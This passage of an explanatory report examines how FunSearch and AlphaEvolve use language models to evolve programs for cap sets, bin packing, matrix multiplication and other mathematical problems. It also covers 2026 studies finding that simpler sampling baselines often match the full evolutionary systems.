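| 1,732,100 | 3,003 | 2.2195 |

This run had therefore beaten the old record within 840 calls. About 95% of the calls went into finding the last 75 strings. How rare success looks depends a lot on the target. A new record was easy to reach with this skeleton, but the full set took more than a million calls even in the best run.

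### Removing one part at a time

The team also ran FunSearch on I(15,10) with individual parts removed, five times for each version.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |

Without evolution, the model got the same starting prompt every time, which amounts to repeated sampling. Without the skeleton, it had to write a program that listed all the candidates in order, instead of a function that scored one candidate at a time.

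Five runs are too few to conclude much from these counts. If removing a part made no difference, both successes would still come from the complete version 22% of the time. The average size of the best sets is more informative. It fell most when the skeleton or evolution was removed, while the single-island version still found large sets.

### Random mutations instead of a language model

To test whether any source of varied programs would have worked as well, the team swapped the model and kept the rest of FunSearch, again running each model five times on I(15,10). StarCoder, which has 15 billion parameters, never found the full set, but it found sets large enough to beat the old capacity bound.

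The other replacement used no language model. It inserted a new variable at a random place in an existing program and set it to the result of a random operation (such as a product, logarithm or maximum) on existing variables or random constants. It also deleted each existing operation with probability 0.1 and sometimes swapped an operation or one of its inputs for another.

The researchers tried to design these mutations so that they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and kept having to add operations they had missed. Even so, random mutation was far slower. According to Davis, it needed more than a million programs to come within 800 strings of the full set, whereas the best Codey run was 468 strings short after 840 calls. After more than 50 million programs, about 25 times as many as FunSearch needed, every random run was still at least 240 strings short and had stopped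 improving.

The researchers concluded that the language model was critical. But they also wrote that the random results "still exceeded our expectations", and they credited the skeleton and the evolutionary search. The capacity formula supports giving those two some of the credit. A set 240 strings short has 2,763 strings, which gives a bound of 2.2191. If the best random run came close to that, it too would have beaten the old record of 2.2180. However, the symmetric skeleton that made this possible came from studying a program that Codey had written.

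### Comparison with a SAT solver

Fred Tyrrell set the 2.2180 record by finding I(11,7) with a SAT solver, a program that searches systematically for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. He added constraints that he devised partly by educated guesswork. For the comparison, the FunSearch team split each problem into 1,024 cases by fixing ten yes-or-no variables in every possible way. They ran a leading solver, CP-SAT, on each case for at least 50 hours, so each target took more than 50,000 hours of solver time.

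| Method | I(9,5) | I(10,6) | I(11,7) | I(12,7) | I(15,10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | yes | no | no | no | no |
| FunSearch | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SAT solver with Tyrrell's constraints | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| FunSearch with symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because neither method had extra information. FunSearch solved three more targets than the solver in those rows. I(15,10) is weaker evidence because FunSearch found it only after the researchers restricted its search to symmetric sets, and they didn't give the solver the same restriction.

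### Bin packing

The team also tested FunSearch on a practical problem, online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and must be packed into as few fixed-size bins as possible. The standard rules are first fit, which puts each item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch evolved a function that scores the bins for each new item.

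Ten runs of FunSearch produced rules for packing simulated items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve. In tests with 10,000 items, these rules used on average 0.44% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90% for best fit and 4.20% for first fit. Every run beat both.

FunSearch's rules do well by avoiding small gaps that no later item can fill. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) worked out how one rule behaves on a second set of problems, where items measure 20 to 100 units and bins hold 150. The rule places an item in a bin if that would leave at most 7 units free, and otherwise in the first bin where more than 21 would remain. The Weibull rule was much harder to interpret, because it subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score.

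Herrmann and Pallez devised a simpler two-parameter rule that performs better. They also found no earlier research on online packing with these distributions of item sizes. FunSearch had therefore beaten general-purpose rules on problems that specialists had not yet tried to solve.

The gains also do not carry over to other kinds of items. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) compared ten rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets in *Beyond the Hype*. Best fit came first overall, and one of FunSearch's rules came second, but its Weibull rule used the most excess bins on every dataset, including one with Weibull-distributed items.

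### What later work changed

Later searches needed far fewer model calls. In X-evolve, the model marks parts of its program as adjustable and suggests several options for each, and an ordinary search then tries the combinations. Zhai and colleagues found a 512-point cap set in three of five runs, compared with 4 of 140 for FunSearch. They typically needed fewer than 20,000 model calls for good results, and raised the capacity bound to 2.2203. But their prompt contained a hint to compare positions i and −i, as FunSearch's winning program had done, so part of the improvement may come from knowing what a solution looks like.

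A December 2024 update to the announcement *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) reports that a general-purpose model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had made code-specialised models unnecessary. FunSearch also became cheap enough for small projects. The experiments in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) cost about $10 in total. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can evolve code in any programming language, while FunSearch focused on Python.

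The record of 512 points still stands, but Holden has since given a short derivation of it. He starts from Hill's 112-point set and replaces two of its six coordinates with four new ones. The 16 points where both replaced coordinates are zero each produce eight new points, and the other 96 produce four each, for a total of 8·16 + 4·96 = 512. The result is FunSearch's set, up to a change of coordinates. The same method turns a known 236-point set in seven dimensions into a 1,104-point set in nine dimensions, which is a new record. Holden used GPT-6 Astra to help with the exploration, code and writing.

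Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, has since proved that the capacity C is greater than 2.2292, improving on FunSearch's lower bound of 2.2202. Earlier constructions, including FunSearch's, required the small building blocks to be free of lines. Lu allows lines in the blocks and prevents them from appearing in the final set by other means. The gain of 0.0090 is about four times the 0.0022 that FunSearch had added to the previous record.

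## AlphaEvolve, from matrix multiplication to 67 mathematical problems

FunSearch could rewrite only one short function inside a human-written program. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite hundreds of lines at once. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Google also uses some of the programs it found to run its data centres and train its models.

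### One turn of the loop

The user supplies a working program and an evaluator, and marks the parts of the program that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest stays fixed, like FunSearch's skeleton. The starting code can be as simple as a function that returns a constant.

AlphaEvolve starts each turn by drawing a parent program for the model to edit and several others as inspiration. The prompt contains these programs and their scores, the rules for writing an edit, and any background the user has provided, such as equations or whole papers. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the prompt includes an earlier version of an image classifier that was 79.6% accurate and the current one, at 86.2%, along with a request for a new idea. The model's reply is that the network is too small and that a different optimiser would help. The model writes its edit as pairs of code blocks, one with the exact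 lines to find and the other with their replacements.

AlphaEvolve can also vary the instructions in the prompt. It can fill gaps in them with randomly chosen alternatives the user wrote. It can also have a model suggest instructions, which it stores and evolves in a second database.

Two models wrote the edits in the 2025 experiments. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast, wrote most of them, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ideas.

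The evaluator first runs each new program on a small test to catch faulty code, and moves on to harder tests only if the program does well. For example, if a one-minute test rejects 95% of candidates and the full evaluation takes ten hours, a thousand candidates would take about 517 hours of computing instead of 10,000. However, the small test may reject a program that would have done well on the harder ones.

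The new program then joins a database that combines islands, as in FunSearch, with MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each of many different kinds. Users can also score programs on several measures at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves results on the one measure the user cares about, perhaps because programs that excel on different measures give the model more varied examples.

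### Why thousands of samples were enough

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples rather than FunSearch's millions, partly because it uses better models and includes more context in its prompts. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, and its prompts contained little besides earlier functions.

Each sample can also lead to many tests. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner illustrate this in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* with a search for a graph, a network of points and edges. Adding or removing an edge takes almost no computation, but calling a language model takes a lot. If each call produces one graph, a few thousand calls test a few thousand graphs. If each call instead produces a program that searches for graphs, and the evaluator runs it for 100 seconds, a single call can lead to millions of tests. Georgiev and colleagues call this search mode. The "thousands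 of samples" are therefore search programs, which together try a far larger number of objects.

Each program starts from the best object found so far, and its score depends on how much it improves that object. The highest-scoring programs tend to make large changes early in the search and small refinements later. The final object is often the product of several programs, so running the last one from scratch might not reproduce it.

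The team adopted search mode after failing on their first problem, which concerns how evenly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. They had asked AlphaEvolve for the function directly, but each call produced only one candidate. To test more, they had the evaluator try thousands of simple variations, but this imposed their own search method on the system, and the results were poor. Search mode later improved the known bounds on several closely related problems. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the team never returned to the first problem.

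A program that constructs the object directly can still be a better choice than one that searches for it. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction works best for highly symmetric objects, which tend to have short descriptions. People can also learn from the resulting program, as they did from FunSearch's program for a 512-point cap set, whereas search programs are usually hard to interpret.

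### Matrix multiplication as a search problem

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices A and B in the usual way takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries in the result is a sum of two products. The lower-left entry, for example, is a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) lists all seven products. Two of them are a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) and (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁. Their sum is the lower-left entry, because the two a₂₂b₁₁ terms cancel. The method saves a multiplication by using the same products in more than one entry.

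Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. Applied recursively, Strassen's method multiplies two n×n matrices in about n^2.807 steps instead of n³. A 4×4 method with r multiplications, applied the same way, gives an exponent of log₄ r, which is 2.8074 for 49 and 2.7925 for 48. The number of additions affects only the constant factor.

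To turn this into a search, mathematicians write the task as a tensor, here a table with three axes. The axes list the 16 entries of A, the 16 entries of B and the 16 entries of the result. A cell contains 1 if the product of its A and B entries is one of the terms added to get its result entry, and 0 otherwise. Of the 4,096 cells, 64 contain 1.

A single multiplication takes a weighted sum of A's entries, with weights u, times a weighted sum of B's entries, with weights v, and adds the product to the results with weights w. It contributes u_i·v_j·w_k to cell (i, j, k). A method with R multiplications is therefore a set of weights that satisfies

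T_ijk = Σ u_ir·v_jr·w_kr, summed over r = 1, …, R,

for every cell. With R = 48, there are 2,304 unknown weights and 4,096 equations. A computer can check a proposed solution at once, but finding the smallest possible R is so hard that nobody knew it even for 3×3 matrices when AlphaEvolve appeared.

AlphaEvolve edited a program that searches for the weights, rather than writing the weights itself. It started from a standard program that sets them at random and then adjusts them step by step to shrink the error in the equations. The evaluator ran each edited program on several matrix sizes from many random starts. It recorded the lowest R the program reached and the share of starts that reached it. Recording the share allowed the search to make progress even while R stayed the same. To rule out approximate solutions, the evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer.

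One of the evolved programs took 15 mutations to reach. It begins with smaller weights, adds random noise that fades during the run, and replaces some weights at random to keep the search from getting stuck. It also applies a growing penalty to weights far from integers or half-integers. Most of these are familiar kinds of machine learning trick, and the achievement was finding a combination that worked.

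| Matrices | Previous record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

Of the 54 sizes the team tried, AlphaEvolve matched the record on 38 and improved it on 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). It fell short on the other two.

### How new was the 48?

Novikov and colleagues describe the 4×4 result as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had already found a method with 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed, but they can't be applied recursively to larger matrices.

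A more awkward predecessor is a paper that Igor Kaporin published in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's announcement. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, credit it with a similar result. Kaporin's method can't be written without complex numbers, though. AlphaEvolve's version also used complex numbers, but by June 2025 Dumas and colleagues had found an equivalent one that uses only fractions. They inserted a matrix and its inverse between A and B, which changes the weights but leaves the product and the count of 48 multiplications unchanged.

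The fraction-only version originally needed 315 additions and other operations on top of the multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, cut this to 204. For large n, the method then needs about 7.375·n^2.7925 operations in total, compared with 5.727·n^2.8074 for a well-tuned method with 49 multiplications. By these leading terms, the new method needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about 24 million rows. If the computer first converts the matrices into a more convenient form, the best constants are 5.667 for the new method and 5 for the older one, and the threshold falls to around 4,500 rows.

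Nobody had got below 48 multiplications for ordinary numbers by October 2026. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) helps explain why small changes to AlphaEvolve's solution don't lower the count. A popular search method looks for two products that share a factor and rewrites them. AlphaEvolve's solution belongs to an infinite family in which no two products share a factor, so this method finds no pair to rewrite.

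AlphaEvolve has also contributed to more theoretical work on the matrix multiplication exponent, which concerns very large matrices. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a better upper bound, found with an optimiser that AlphaEvolve helped to design. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which would supersede that bound. Maier describes the claim in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

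### Other mathematics and Google's own systems

The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, always starting from a simple or random construction. Some improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 unit spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. On a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, it lowered a bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. Many of the constructions it matched were probably already the best possible. The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. Gómez-Serrano and Tao, who were outside DeepMind, suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to set them up.

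Google's data centres offered a practical version of the packing problem. When a machine runs out of memory but still has processor time free, the spare processor time goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing a machine for each new job. If the job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

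The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would take equal shares of both resources. A machine where the job takes half of each scores −3, and one where it takes 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory scores −5.25. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it everywhere. It recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. A bad rule could have wasted capacity but not broken anything, because it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already identified as suitable.

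AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for dividing up the large matrix multiplications used to train Gemini. The team used half of the real matrix shapes to guide the search and the other half to test the result. The new rule made the multiplication code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The automated search took days and replaced months of engineering work. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the code that runs a trained model by 32%, and experts confirmed that the new code was correct for all inputs. It simplified a chip circuit too, but this was less of a gain because Google's standard design tools found the same simplification later in the process.

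These deployments are better evidence of usefulness than a mathematical record is, because Google measured them against systems its engineers had already tuned and had strong reasons to improve. But Google doesn't report how many such projects failed.

### Switching off one part at a time

Novikov and colleagues tested how much AlphaEvolve's parts contributed on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the touching spheres. On both, they tried a version without evolution, in which the model received the same starting program every time, and a version without background information in the prompt. On matrix multiplication, they also tried using a small model alone instead of the mixture, limiting edits to the function that measures the error, and not evolving the instructions. They concluded that every part made a significant difference.

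The AlphaEvolve paper reports these results only as curves of an aggregated score against the computing budget used. Each curve averages over all the targets, with a shaded band for the variation among three runs. The curves rank the versions at equal budgets, but the score isn't a number of multiplications. Readers can't tell whether the small model alone would have missed the 48-multiplication method or just found it later. They also can't tell how many more samples the version without evolution would have needed to catch up. The team didn't include random mutations, the control that had done surprisingly well in the FunSearch experiments.

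### Sixty-seven problems

In their larger study, published in November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, including both solved and open ones. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it for several. The researchers also reported where AlphaEvolve failed. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average.

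Besides search mode, the researchers used a generalizer mode, in which the program has to produce a construction for any size n and its score is an average over many sizes. They hoped the model would find a pattern in small cases and generalize it. This mode worked better when they showed AlphaEvolve the best solutions for small n only. With less data to fit, the model seemed to search for more basic ideas.

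Generalizer mode produced the study's most interesting results, which concern Kakeya and Nikodym sets. As with cap sets, the points have whole-number coordinates that wrap around, this time at a prime number p. A Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. For three coordinates and primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

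p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. With p = 13, this is 697 of the 2,197 points. The first two terms match the best earlier construction, so the improvement is in the smaller terms. Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, derived the formula and a proof, and AlphaProof turned the proof into one that Lean could check.

This chain of systems failed with four coordinates. The size of AlphaEvolve's set depended on elliptic curves, and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it by hand. The set was also close to one in the literature, although nobody had given AlphaEvolve the paper. The researchers think a person could have found the set by trial and error, but it would have taken a lot of time.

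In a Nikodym set, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think struggled to analyse them. Building on this idea, the mathematicians used simpler surfaces and some randomness to construct a smaller set than any known before. Tao worked out the details in a separate paper.

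### What one hint did

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for Nikodym sets in two dimensions, with q, the number of values per coordinate, equal to the square of a prime. The best known sets leave out about q^(3/2) of the q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out some multiple of q·log q points. For q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million, while q·log q is about 94,000.

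The researchers then reran the experiment, telling AlphaEvolve that a set of the better size was possible but not how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a small multiple of q^(3/2) points, and eventually found several different constructions of the best known size.

The unaided run was therefore a poor guide to what the system could do. The hint may have kept the search from getting stuck on the weaker kind of construction, or the exponent 3/2 may have led the model to draw on something in its training data. Georgiev and colleagues don't report enough runs to tell, and they call the size of the effect curious.

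On other problems, AlphaEvolve needed more help. One such problem is to find a small set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The score is the square of the set's size, divided by n, and lower is better. On its own, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record of 2.6571. After the researchers gave it code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets, it reached 2.6390. They found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the particular problem wrote the prompt.

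Longer runs could also change the result. On one problem about functions, a quick AlphaEvolve experiment raised a lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which follow the slope of the score. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also found gradient-based methods after a few hours, and eventually reached 0.961.

### Where it failed

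AlphaEvolve searched for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, including those of Sidorenko, Crouzeix and Smale, and found none. These failures are weak evidence about AlphaEvolve's abilities, because the conjectures may be true, in which case no counterexamples exist.

Problems with known answers are more informative. For one classical inequality, the best constant is about 1.5675. Search mode reached 1.5080, and generalizer mode reached only 1.5 until the researchers added hints, which raised the result to about 1.533. In another task, the researchers hid the fact that the problem was about counting prime numbers. AlphaEvolve found that the Möbius function, a standard tool of number theory, was important, but its bound of 0.938 fell short of the 0.9926 that mathematicians had reached long ago by the same method. On polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1, its results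 got worse once the degree rose much above 40.

Some of the quick successes are weak evidence of discovery. On three classical inequalities, AlphaEvolve guessed the right kind of function almost at once, probably because the model recognised the problems from its training data. An inequality about polynomials is better evidence. The researchers believed they knew the exact range of valid constants and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it, but they had overlooked the consequences of a condition in the problem, and the search showed that the range was slightly larger. They then proposed two corrected inequalities, both of which another mathematician has since proved.

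### Which problems suit AlphaEvolve

Georgiev and colleagues judge that AlphaEvolve works best when the score rises smoothly as the answer improves. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, scoring an arrangement by the distances between the cylinders worked better than counting the touching pairs, because it gave credit for near misses. They also recommend running related problems together, since a search method that works for one problem size often works for others.

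*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* says that AlphaEvolve excels at results that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress requires a deep new idea. At the launch, the mathematician Simon Frieder similarly told Scientific American, for *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, that AlphaEvolve would probably apply only to a "narrow slice" of tasks.

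The few hours of preparation per problem may also understate the human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months refining their problem statements and scores. They often realised what they should have asked for only after seeing the first results. The two accounts are compatible if most of Georgiev and colleagues' problems came with a clear quantity to maximise. Scientific problems often don't, and finding the right quantity is a large part of the work. Later experiments with simpler search methods also raise the question of how much of AlphaEvolve's success depended on how the problems were formulated.

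### Results since then

A construction can also prove that a problem is hard. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, describe how AlphaEvolve found combinatorial structures that strengthen known limits on approximation for problems including the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Such limits mean that, if P and NP differ, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a certain percentage of the best one.

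In May 2026, the AlphaEvolve team published a list of further results. The mathematical results include help with several Erdős problems and better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before a given pattern becomes unavoidable. In quantum computing, AlphaEvolve suggested circuits for simulating molecules on Google's Willow processor with a tenth of the error of earlier circuits. It also raised a neural network's success rate at finding workable plans for a power grid from 14% to over 88%, and reduced one type of DNA sequencing error by 30%.

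AlphaEvolve also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and Google now uses it regularly to design its chips. Outside Google, Klarna reports using it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic reports using it to find routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous ones. The list includes only successes, and it omits how many samples they took and whether the companies tried anything simpler.

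When AlphaEvolve launched in 2025, some researchers reserved judgement until people outside DeepMind could test it. Outside testing has become easier since July 2026, when Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

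## The same problems attacked with simpler search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both put earlier programs back into the prompt, and both teams reported worse results without this step. But removing a part from a system designed around it doesn't show how well a simpler system could do on the same budget. In 2026, several groups tested this directly, mostly on problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and found that much simpler methods often do about as well as the full evolutionary systems.

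### ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve

AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so most of these comparisons use open-source systems built on the same plan, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Sakana AI designed ShinkaEvolve to need fewer samples, mainly by changing how it spends them:

- It can pick a program to edit with probability proportional to s/(1 + N), where s rises with the program's score and N is the number of offspring the program already has. This favours good programs that it has rarely tried.
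- It compares the code of each new program with earlier ones. If two are very similar, it asks a language model whether the difference is meaningful, so as not to waste an evaluation on a near-copy.
- It draws on several language models and gives more of the work to those whose edits have improved scores the most.

ShinkaEvolve also has a model summarise what has worked so far, and adds the resulting advice to later prompts.

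### Nine problems for $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Gideoni had interned at Sakana AI and Risi works there, so they had little reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad.

The first method, independent sampling, repeatedly draws programs from the model and keeps the best one. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, starts with 20 independent programs. Each prompt in the next generation includes three randomly chosen programs from the previous one, with their scores. Any program that runs without errors is eligible, and a higher score doesn't improve its chance of being chosen. After ten generations, the method starts again from scratch.

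All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same short prompts and $20 of model calls per problem, which paid for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve. The problems include the 26 circles and the touching spheres from earlier sections, and the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
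|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio of 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
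| Heilbronn, 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and lost on three. The results are therefore better evidence against ShinkaEvolve's elaborate selection rules than against the idea of showing the model earlier programs.

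AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more background information, so its column isn't a fair comparison. None of the methods that Gideoni and colleagues ran for $20 came close to its 593 touching spheres. They also ran OpenEvolve for 300 rounds with OpenAI models. It failed to run on three problems and did poorly on most of the others, scoring 2.541 on the circles and finding 348 spheres.

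The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. On ten hard optimisation tasks from programming contests, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight when each method could write 50 programs. In ten machine learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for them, in six, but independent sampling beat it in only two. The model's first drafts almost never ran in these competitions, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let it debug its programs.

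### The formulation and the prompt

Gideoni and colleagues argue that the choice of search method matters less than what people decide before the search starts. They tested this by changing the formulation of the uncertainty inequality, a problem about a function and its Fourier transform, which breaks the function down into waves. Each of the two has a distance from zero beyond which it never goes negative. The aim is to find how small the product of these two distances can be. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on the smallest possible product, so a smaller product is better.

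AlphaEvolve's formulation builds the function from the first four members of a standard family of polynomials, which leaves only three numbers to choose. All the methods got 0.3521, slightly better than the 0.3523 known before AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to reduce rounding errors. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, again for $20. The new formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times the 0.0002 gained by search alone.

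They also made the circle problem harder by capping the radii at 0.1, and all three methods ended at 2.514. On problems like these, every method reaches the limit set by the formulation. But the table shows that on the second autocorrelation inequality and the Heilbronn problem, the methods' results still differed widely when the money ran out.

The prompt can also change the result. ShinkaEvolve's default circle-packing prompt includes the sum to beat and hints such as using circles of different sizes, placing some at the corners and edges, and using a particular optimisation routine. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its record packing in three of three runs. With a prompt that only stated the problem, it did so in one of three. Six runs are too few to rule out chance. If the prompt made no difference, four successes would still split three to one in favour of the default prompt 20%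 of the time.

The same hints slightly lowered the simple methods' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that Sakana AI wrote the hints to prevent mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Independent sampling did match ShinkaEvolve's record within 1,000 samples when it was given a function that computes the best radii for given centres. ShinkaEvolve's apparent efficiency in finding a record packing after only 150 samples may therefore be partly due to its prompt.

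### Hill Sampling

Gideoni and colleagues' methods don't favour good programs at all. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, added only the simplest form of selection:

1. Ask the model for N separate edits of the best program so far.
2. Run and score each edited program.
3. If the top one scores at least as high as the best so far, put it in its place, and repeat.

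The search uses no islands or archive and gives the model one program at a time. Beck and colleagues used open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, a different one for each problem, on eight H100 GPUs. The best results came with N = 512.

| Problem | Model | Samples | Time | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles (higher is better) | gpt-oss-20b | 7,168 | 4 h 33 min | 2.63598308 | 2.63586276 |
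| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | Mistral Small 3.1 | 35,840 | 12 h | 0.38089767 | 0.38092304 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | OLMo 3.1 32B | 1,024 | 1 h 13 min | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |

The circle packing was a record among published methods if no overlap is allowed, but it beat the previous best by less than a hundred-millionth. It matters more that a small open model and a three-step loop found it in an afternoon. On the Erdős problem, Hill Sampling beat AlphaEvolve but not TTT-Discover, which reached 0.380876 with a much larger model that it also trains during the search.

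Beck and colleagues also compared Hill Sampling, which keeps the best program, with repeated edits of the original program, using the same number of samples and three runs each. Hill Sampling did clearly better on the circle problem. On the Erdős problem, repeated edits did well on average, but none of their runs matched the best Hill Sampling run. The two methods did not differ significantly on the set problem.

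They then put parts of the evolutionary systems back in and tested them on the Erdős problem. They tried keeping several top programs, adding random or dissimilar ones, and running separate subpopulations. All of these made the results worse.

The poor result on sets seems to come from the setup. The starting code searched only integers below 250, while the best known sets span a far wider range. Beck and colleagues ran the search again without that code, using gpt-oss-20b and a prompt that described what good sets look like. The score rose from 96% to 99% of AlphaEvolve's, although the change of model may explain some of the gain. Removing the starting code and hints worsened the result on the Erdős problem but not on the circles.

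### A better average and a worse best sample

Beck and colleagues also tried training the model during the search, using a method called evolution strategies. In each round, they made 64 slightly different copies of the model by adding random noise to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They scored programs written by each copy, then shifted the original weights towards the noise that had produced better scores.

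On the circle problem, training raised the average score, but its best program was worse than the best one found with the size of the shift set to zero, which leaves only the random noise. Ordinary sampling from the unchanged model found a better program than either.

A search keeps only its best sample, so its result depends on the spread of the scores as well as their average. Suppose a model's programs score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and training raises the average to 60 but narrows the standard deviation to 5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 samples will average about 82 before training and 76 after it. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect on benchmarks, where it often raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) and sometimes lowers the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

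Lost variety is probably not the whole explanation. Beck and colleagues raised the temperature whenever the model's answers became less varied, which kept the answers varied but didn't produce better programs. Training on the best of eight programs from each copy, instead of on a single one, didn't help either. But they tested only one family of training methods, and TTT-Discover's result on the Erdős problem suggests that others may work better.

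### Putting the machinery back piece by piece

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They tested 30 versions of the search with four models on three problems, using more than 3.1 million samples. Their baseline is almost the same as Hill Sampling. Some versions added the parts of OpenEvolve to it one by one, and others added a form of tree search.

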